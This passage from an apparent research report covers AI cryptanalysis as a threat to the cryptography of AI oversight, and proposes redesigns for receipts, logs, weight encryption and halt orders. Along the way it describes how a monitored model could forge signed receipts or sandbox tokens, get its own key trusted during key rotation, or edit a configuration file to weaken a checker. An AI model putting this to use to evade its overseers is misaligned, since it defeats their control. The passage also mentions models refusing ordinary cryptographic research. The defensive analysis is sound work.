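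VandeHei couldn't establish whether all three companies had complied. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that they had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said that Anthropic had been holding back since October, and both said that Google's research had nearly stopped in November. They also described rules that NSA was considering:

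- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work.
- NSA would get a first look at significant findings.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

On 8 December the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping to protect the companies from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026), so the evidence for the pause still comes mainly from unnamed sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said publicly that the government is right to decide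 how such research proceeds.

It is also unclear how much testing has stopped. The joint statement describes testing before release as current practice, while Reuters' sources say that research at both companies had paused. A company could perhaps run short tests while pausing open-ended research, but it would then lose the kind of research that found the HAWK attack.

### Would a pause work?

The argument for a pause is that it would keep companies from developing attacks that could then be stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might take the companies' work and build on it. Delaying further discoveries would also give defenders time to replace the cryptography already known to be weak.

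Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts the need for care in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing down discovery. Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues that confidence in a scheme must come from surviving attacks. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies, so slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field's reputation. The two AI companies cited her argument in their joint statement.

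Security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) warns that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave the government itself more exposed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, disagrees with Soghoian and thinks a government can largely ban this kind of mathematics in practice. Mowshowitz expects the pause to gain between a few months and a year or two. The companies continue to train better models during the pause, so someone who stole the weights could use them to do the paused research. If the research resumed later, several schemes might break in quick succession. Mowshowitz would still accept a pause if the consequences of a break were bad enough.

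The length of the delay depends on how far behind other developers are. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days, while Mowshowitz guesses about 12 months for discoveries of this kind. On the shorter estimate, a pause that began in October would use up the whole lead by January. MiniMax published its attacks four months after Anthropic published its own, which supports Goldwasser's point about containment. A short delay could still help an organisation that finishes replacing its cryptography in that time, but it would help much less with the many systems that will take years to update.

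### Who can still check the premise

The danger for oversight is that L and M diverge without anyone noticing. If models keep improving while fewer people use them to look for attacks, M may fall while the published value of L stays the same. Under a complete pause, even the developer would not know how far M had fallen. If the work continued in secret, the developer would at least know, as would any agency it told.

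Outside overseers are already losing the ability to test what models can do against cryptography. Anthropic's new policy prohibits using Claude to develop new or improved attacks on widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The safeguards cover both post-quantum and older standards, and apply even to customers the company has verified as security professionals. A business that relies on signed receipts to oversee Claude therefore can't test whether Claude could forge them. It can still use Claude to look for bugs in its cryptographic code, which are the more likely route of attack.

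Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 6 in 100,000 sessions on its Opus model, but those sessions may include much of the work that keeps L up to date. The company acknowledges that it may block some legitimate research, such as the design of new cryptography and some number theory. The cryptographer Grubbs (2026) writes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that leading models were already refusing to help fellow academics with ordinary cryptographic research. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions and small ones to go without. Engineers would also lose help with working out which systems a new attack affects and evaluating replacements.

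If the safeguards also cover the monitored model's own work, they do help overseers by making it harder for the model to spend days developing an attack during a task. They help less if the model already knows an attack when the task begins and only needs to use it.

Developers could tell overseers more without publishing any attack by releasing the reports CIRG asked for on their searches. An entry might record that a named model spent a billion tokens on SLH-DSA and found no improvement. Readers would still learn something from which schemes were missing. Cryptographers drew conclusions about 256-bit curves in much the same way, from a list of what NSA still approved.

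A trusted outside body could instead examine the secret findings and publish only a verdict. Something like this happened in December, when the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The Centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, then told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His statement confirmed that the published security level of some deployed scheme was too high. An overseer would also need the scheme's name and a new figure in bits to recalculate a margin.

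## How the six mechanisms compare and how to redesign them

Overseers who don't have that information need to plan for all three scenarios. The table compares what they would lose in each. The column for scenario A describes designs in common use today. The column for scenario B assumes the overseer has already switched to ML-KEM and ML-DSA where possible, because otherwise the losses would be the same as in A.

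| Mechanism | Guarantee | Main primitives | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Would the overseer notice? | Does it affect old records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed tool outputs | The result came from the tool unchanged | Ed25519 or a MAC, with SHA-256 | Model can forge signed receipts; MACs hold | Same | No receipt is good evidence | No | Yes, every receipt the model carried |
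| Tamper-evident logs | Nobody changed earlier entries | SHA-256, with Ed25519 or P-256 on tree heads | Model can forge tree heads; saved roots still protect old entries | Same | Model can replace entries | In A and B, by comparing tree heads; in C, only with a full copy | In C, or if nobody saved a root |
| Encrypted weights and attested hardware | Only approved machines can decrypt the weights | AES, P-384, RSA | A fake machine can get the data key | Same | A thief can read the encrypted file | Rarely | Yes, recorded transfers |
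| Watermarks and labels | The mark identifies the source | Keyed function for watermarks, signature for labels | Model can forge labels; most watermarks hold | Same | Model can forge both | Only by checking a record of outputs | Yes, labels that nobody renewed |
| Detecting hidden messages | No message has a meaning the overseer misses | None; assumes the model uses cryptography badly | Hiding with RSA or elliptic curves gets weaker | Hiding with lattices gets weaker | Hiding with a short key gets weaker | No, in any scenario | Yes, in the overseer's favour |
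| Sandbox authentication | Only approved requests cross the boundary | RSA or P-256, sometimes HMAC | Model can forge tokens; isolation holds | Same | HMAC tokens fail too; isolation holds | Rarely | No, but past requests are in doubt |

Detecting hidden messages is the only mechanism that benefits when cryptography fails, and only if the overseer also knows the attack. An overseer who kept the model's original messages could then decrypt anything hidden in them. Overseers therefore have a reason to store messages that look innocent, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

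With the other five mechanisms, a successful forgery usually looks like normal operation. Logs are a partial exception, because two readers can compare their tree heads and find that they contradict each other. The overseer has nothing to compare a forged receipt or token with unless they arrange it, for example by getting a second copy of the result directly from the tool.

Failures of secrecy do the most lasting damage, since nobody can make a recorded transfer secret again. The overseer can often save old evidence by renewing it in time or having an independent copy. In a sandbox, replacing the broken scheme stops further forgeries, but the overseer may never find out which earlier requests were genuine.

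### Deadlines for post-quantum replacement

In scenario A, every affected mechanism needs a replacement for RSA and elliptic curves. NSA advises operators of national security systems to start by listing the cryptography they depend on. They should prioritize firmware signatures and keys built into hardware, which they may be unable to change after purchase. Otto reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

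In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Vought (2026), the director of the White House budget office, sets a timetable for other federal agencies. Their most important systems should have post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures in 2031, and the remaining systems should be migrated by 2035. Otto writes that an executive order moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030, but Vought's memo, which implements the order, still includes the phases after 2030.

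Anthropic and OpenAI set a target of the first half of 2027 for their own systems, at least three and a half years before the federal date for key exchange. Their critical systems are due to finish even earlier.

Replacing key exchange before signatures makes sense if the threat is a future quantum computer. An adversary can record traffic now and decrypt it later, but can't forge a signature until the computer exists. A monitored model with an attack that runs on ordinary computers could forge signatures today, so overseers should replace signatures at the same time as key exchange. Valsorda (2026) likewise writes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that post-quantum authentication, once a task for later, is now a current one.

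Signatures will probably take longer, though. Ryan notes that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, while ML-DSA is only beginning to appear in software. Valsorda recommends RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the P-384 curve as a stopgap where ML-DSA isn't available. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. This is a guess based on published advice, which could change.

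R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) distinguishes starting the transition immediately from finishing it immediately. Some steps have to happen in order, since an operator can't issue new certificates before setting up the authority that signs them. Supply is also limited. As of September, only 16 post-quantum implementations had the certification federal buyers look for.

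### Chrome's deadline

The web offers an example of a fast replacement. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) counted about one in four unexpired web certificates as coming from such an authority. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, so most sites will get a replacement at their next routine renewal.

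Short lifetimes and automatic renewal make this possible in just over three months. By contrast, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) describes an effort to add signatures to the internet's naming system for federal domains. The deadline was December 2009, and some of those domains are still unsigned.

Chrome's rule doesn't cover private certificate authorities, which organisations run for themselves. Sandboxes and internal tools often use these, so an overseer can't rely on Chrome's deadline to ensure that their keys are found and replaced.

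Under the rule, Chrome will still accept authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys, which had a lower published security level than P-256. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, infers from this that the undisclosed weakness may have made P-256 weaker than 2,048-bit RSA, but can't tell by how much.

### Hybrid schemes

A *hybrid scheme* combines two schemes so that an attacker must break both. CIRG recommends hybrids whose parts rest on different mathematics.

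In a hybrid key exchange, the two ends run an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange side by side, then join the two shared secrets and derive the final key from the result. If an attacker breaks one exchange, the secret from the other still protects the key. Valsorda points out that NSA now allows this combination, after previously advising against hybrids.

In a hybrid signature, the signer signs the same data with two schemes, and the checker accepts it only if both signatures are valid. Accepting either signature would be weaker than using a single scheme, because a forger could choose which scheme to attack.

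Combining elliptic curves with lattices adds no security over lattices alone in scenarios A, B or C. In scenario A, only the lattice half is still secure. In scenario B both halves fail, and they also fail in scenario C because each scenario includes the failures of the one before. The hybrid helps if lattices fail before elliptic curves or if the new post-quantum software has a bug. If the reported weakness does affect 256-bit curves, a hybrid of Ed25519 and ML-DSA has already lost part of this benefit.

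A hybrid signature needs a part that uses neither elliptic curves nor lattices, such as SLH-DSA, to stay secure in scenario B. Key exchange has no hash-based equivalent, but an overseer who controls both ends can install a random 256-bit key by hand and include it with the other secrets in the final key-derivation step. A model that broke the elliptic curve and ML-KEM would still lack the installed key.

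Suppose ML-DSA has a 4% chance of failing over ten years and SLH-DSA has a 1% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.04%. The real figure is probably higher, since a model that can break one scheme is more likely to be able to break the other. A hybrid also protects old records, because if one scheme fails, the other keeps receipts from before the replacement credible.

Hybrid signatures can require little extra computation. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) found that adding an elliptic-curve signature to ML-DSA-44 raised the signing time from 0.185 to 0.207 milliseconds. Vought warns that the added complexity brings its own risks and calls hybrids a stopgap. The elliptic-curve half is a stopgap, because quantum computers will eventually break it, but a hybrid of lattice-based and hash-based signatures could stay in place for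 longer.

### Hash-based signatures

SLH-DSA survives scenario B because it uses no lattices or other algebraic structure. According to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), its security depends only on the hash function resisting second preimages and producing random-looking output. A collision attack on the hash function would therefore not be enough to forge signatures.

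An overseer can accidentally lose this advantage. If the test runner signs only a SHA-256 fingerprint of its report, a model that can produce two reports with the same fingerprint can swap one for the other without breaking SLH-DSA. The runner should give the signing software the full report.

SLH-DSA comes in 12 versions, with "small" and "fast" variants that trade size against speed, as *Assessing the Real-World Impact of Post-Quantum Cryptography on WPA-Enterprise Networks* (2026) explains. *Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication* (2025) gives the sizes for ML-DSA. The times below come from the blockchain tests.

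| Scheme | Signature size | Time to sign | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 0.185 ms | 0.046 ms |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 0.251 ms | 0.066 ms |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 0.305 ms | 0.106 ms |
| SLH-DSA-128s (small) | 7,856 bytes | 279 ms | 0.300 ms |

The fast version at the same security level produces 17,088-byte signatures. The small version takes about 1,500 times as long to sign as ML-DSA-44, which limits it to fewer than four signatures per second in this test. Checking a signature is still quick.

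These figures are acceptable for keys that sign rarely. If a log signs a tree head every minute with SLH-DSA-128s, signing uses about 0.5% of a processor core's time, and a year of signatures takes up 4.1 gigabytes. A tool that signs hundreds of results per second would need ML-DSA or a MAC. SLH-DSA is also a poor fit for small devices. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) found that signing with ML-DSA-44 on Raspberry Pi computers used 1.3% to 24% more energy than signing with an elliptic curve, while SLH-DSA used so much more that the comparison needed a logarithmic scale.

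Another hash-based scheme, XMSS, has signatures less than a tenth the size of SLH-DSA's at comparable security, but the signer must track which one-time keys it has used. If someone restores the signer from an old backup, it might use a key twice, which could allow forgeries. An overseer who can't rule this out should use SLH-DSA despite its larger signatures.

### Crypto-agility and the replacement path

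*Crypto-agility*, the ability to replace a cryptographic scheme quickly, starts with an inventory of keys. For each key, the overseer records its algorithm, where it is stored, which programs trust it and how to change it. Vought recommends automated tools for the inventory, because people miss algorithms embedded in software libraries and hardware.

Each receipt, token and log entry should also include its format version and algorithm. These *versioned formats* let a checker handle old and new records during a transition. The checker needs its own list of permitted algorithms, and the signature should cover the version number. Otherwise a forger could label a message with a broken algorithm that the checker still supports.

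Vought advises agencies to select algorithms in configuration files so that administrators can switch algorithms without new software. In an oversight system, a coding agent with administrator rights could edit that file to make the checker accept a weak algorithm, so the file has to be stored where the agent can't write to it.

The overseer should rehearse replacing a cryptographic scheme before an emergency. For example, the staff could change the log's signature scheme on a test system, then on the live one, and measure how long it takes for every reader to reject the old key. A rehearsal can reveal programs missing from the inventory.

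The process for replacing a broken signature scheme may depend on that same scheme. Suppose a checker trusts an Ed25519 key and accepts a new key if the old one has signed it. In scenario A, a model that can forge Ed25519 signatures can use one to make the checker accept a key of its own. If the checker switches to ML-DSA this way, the model can get its own ML-DSA key trusted without breaking ML-DSA.

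Adding the right new key isn't enough either, because a program must also stop accepting the old one. Hurst warns that if someone can forge certificates under an old root, every program that still trusts that root is exposed, including those that already trust its replacement.

The path is safer if staff install the new key in person. Alternatively, the overseer can install a backup SLH-DSA public key in every checker beforehand, keep the private key offline, and use it to sign the replacement. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* recommends SLH-DSA for this kind of emergency use. If ML-DSA later fails, the backup key lets the overseer start again securely, but it can't make the ML-DSA receipts already issued trustworthy.

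Some hardware may not support a replacement algorithm. Garrett reports that most TPM security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. He estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, keeping a P-256 key in the chip may still be safer than storing a stronger key on disk.

That comparison is less reassuring for an overseer, because a monitored model usually can't open the machine and extract the key, so a weak curve might be its best way in. Before signing a contract for equipment, the overseer should ask how to change the algorithm that checks its firmware. Hurst notes that a vendor might answer that the customer would have to replace the circuit board.

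### One-time authentication codes

Every scheme so far fails in scenario C. A *one-time authentication code* doesn't, because its security comes from a random key that the attacker doesn't know and no computation can reveal. The sender and receiver share a list of these keys and use each one for a single message.

Suppose a halt order has four blocks of just under 16 bytes each, giving the command, the job, a serial number and the time. The software treats the blocks as numbers m₁ to m₄ and calculates with remainders after division by a prime p close to 2¹²⁸. These remainders form a *field*, a set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) all work. The key consists of two random numbers from the field, r and s, which take 16 bytes each. The tag is

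m₁r⁴ + m₂r³ + m₃r² + m₄r + s.

A small example uses p = 101, the blocks 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the key r = 7 and s = 20. Dividing 7⁴, 7³ and 7² by 101 leaves remainders of 78, 40 and 49, so the sum is 234 + 40 + 196 + 14 + 20 = 504. Dividing 504 by 101 leaves a remainder of 100, which is the tag. The receiver does the same calculation and checks that the result matches the tag.

If a forger changes the last block from 2 to 5, the tag has to increase by 3r. With r = 7 that is 21, so the correct new tag is 121 − 101 = 20. But the forger doesn't know r and can't learn it from the old tag. For every possible r, exactly one value of s would have produced a tag of 100, so all 101 values of r remain equally likely.

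In general, let d₁ to d₄ be the changes to the four blocks and t the change to the tag. The forgery passes only if

d₁r⁴ + d₂r³ + d₃r² + d₄r = t.

At least one block has changed, so this equation has at most four solutions for r. Since r has about 2¹²⁸ equally likely values, the forger succeeds with probability at most about 4 / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹²⁶, or one in 8.5 × 10³⁷. Unlimited computing power doesn't improve these odds, because even a forger who solves the equation doesn't know which r is in the key. The probability that any of a trillion attempts against the same key succeeds is at most about 2⁻⁸⁶.

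The receiver must never accept two messages under one key, because a forger who sees two tags made with it may be able to work out r and s. The receiver uses serial numbers to identify the next key and to reject replays of old orders. The code can't prevent anyone from blocking an order, so the receiving software still has to stop the model by default, as OpenAI's does.

Each message needs 32 bytes of fresh key. If a machine receives permission to continue every ten seconds, it uses about 3.2 million keys a year, or 101 megabytes. 10,000 machines would use about one terabyte. A physical random-number generator producing 1 Mbit/s would need 13 minutes to make a year's keys for one machine and 93 days for all 10,000. The overseer can't use a cipher to stretch a short key, because the scheme would again depend on a hardness assumption.

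Sharing and guarding the keys takes more work than storing them. If two employees each spend an hour a year delivering keys to each machine, delivering keys to 10,000 machines takes 20,000 hours a year. Using a single receiver for a group of machines reduces this work, but its connections to those machines then also need protection. Anyone who copies the list of keys can forge every order until someone replaces the list, and the copying may leave no trace. The list should be on devices that the model can't reach, and the sender and receiver should both delete each key after use.

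These codes also can't replace signatures everywhere. Like MACs, they prove nothing to an outside auditor, and two parties that have never met have no shared list.

### A small deployment

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on eight servers. A test runner signs its reports with Ed25519. A log uses SHA-256 and signs a tree head every minute, also with Ed25519. The company encrypts one terabyte of model weights with AES-256 and sends the data key to the servers over a connection that uses X25519 elliptic-curve key exchange. The overseer signs halt orders and permissions to continue with Ed25519. A model that could forge Ed25519 signatures could defeat all of these protections except the encryption of the weights.

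| Component | First replacement | If structured lattices fail | What remains in scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runner | HMAC-SHA256 with a hand-installed key | No change | A direct copy of the report, and reruns |
| Log | ML-DSA-65 and SLH-DSA-128s on each tree head | Rely on SLH-DSA alone | A full copy kept elsewhere |
| Stored weights | X25519, ML-KEM and an installed key, combined | Rely on the installed key | Limits on outgoing bandwidth |
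| Halt orders and permissions | One-time authentication codes | No change | The codes still work |

The company should first copy the whole log to a disk that the agent can't reach, because no later upgrade can restore entries that the model has already changed. It should then replace the signatures on halt orders and permissions, because the overseer needs both if anything else fails. This change is small, since about 800 megabytes of keys would cover all eight servers for a year.

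The company should next change the connection that delivers the data key. Turning on a hybrid with ML-KEM may need only a change of settings, while adding the installed key may need new software. The company should then encrypt the weights again under a new data key, since someone who recorded an earlier delivery might learn the old one. Encrypting a terabyte at a gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. A thief who already has the old encrypted file could still decrypt it, so the company shouldn't wait for a test result before making these changes.

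The test runner and the log's tree heads come next. The last step is to remove the old Ed25519 public keys from every checker, because a model could keep using forged signatures until they are gone. Known bugs and wrong settings should be fixed throughout, because exploiting them is still easier than breaking the cryptography.

### Which test results should trigger a change

The first set of replacements doesn't depend on a test result, because the companies have confirmed weaknesses in deployed cryptography and Chrome is already withdrawing trust from one of the likely curves. The work should go ahead without delay even if a test finds nothing wrong with elliptic curves.

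The company's next step should be to stop relying on structured lattices if there is a verified attack on a small version of ML-KEM or ML-DSA that runs on ordinary computers and needs at least ten bits less work than the best public method. Such an attack wouldn't break the full scheme, but HAWK-256 lost 26 bits to one discovery, so a smaller gain could be a warning of a larger one. The company would then follow the third column of the table, which it can do quickly because SLH-DSA and the installed keys are already in place.

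Ciphers and hash functions need a different threshold. A faster attack on seven-round AES wouldn't justify replacing anything, as the 2026 result showed. If an attack on AES or SHA-256 reached more rounds than any public one, the company should regularly compare full copies of the log and rerun every test that decides whether to deploy a program. If someone found a practical collision in full SHA-256, the company should stop treating any fingerprint as sufficient evidence.

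These thresholds are judgements, and a company with less safety margin should set lower ones. It should repeat the tests for each new model before giving it access to the servers. If the provider's safeguards block a test, the company should treat that test as inconclusive.

### Is migration enough?

Anthropic and OpenAI write that everyone can address the new weaknesses by taking the steps NSA has laid out. They know more about the undisclosed findings than outside cryptographers do, and they say the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards. Migration also uses widely studied software and works between strangers. Most systems need it because nobody can deliver random keys by hand to every website and customer.

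Hand-delivered keys also carry risks. Vought tells agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys but doesn't give a reason. A plausible one is that such keys are difficult to share across a government. If the chance of a model breaking HMAC-SHA256 in a given year were one in 100,000, and the chance of someone mishandling a list of one-time keys were one in 1,000, replacing HMAC with one-time codes would make forgery more likely.

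The reason to use controls that need no hardness assumption is that nobody can measure the first of those numbers, which depends on what the monitored model knows. Migration replaces one set of unproven assumptions with another, which the same model can study. If the model breaks those too, a control that relies on them may fail when the overseer needs it.

For halt orders, the receiver can require both a one-time code and an HMAC tag made with a separate key, stored and delivered separately. A forger would need to obtain the list of one-time keys and defeat HMAC. In the example, if the two failures are independent, the chance of forgery falls to one in 100 million per year. The tag adds only 32 bytes. If either part is lost by accident, the model stops.

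This is worth doing for controls that send short messages between a few known machines and would do serious harm if they failed. Halt orders and the replacement of trusted keys meet both criteria. Ordinary tool results, web connections and provenance labels mostly don't, so migrating them, with hybrids where practical, is a better use of effort.
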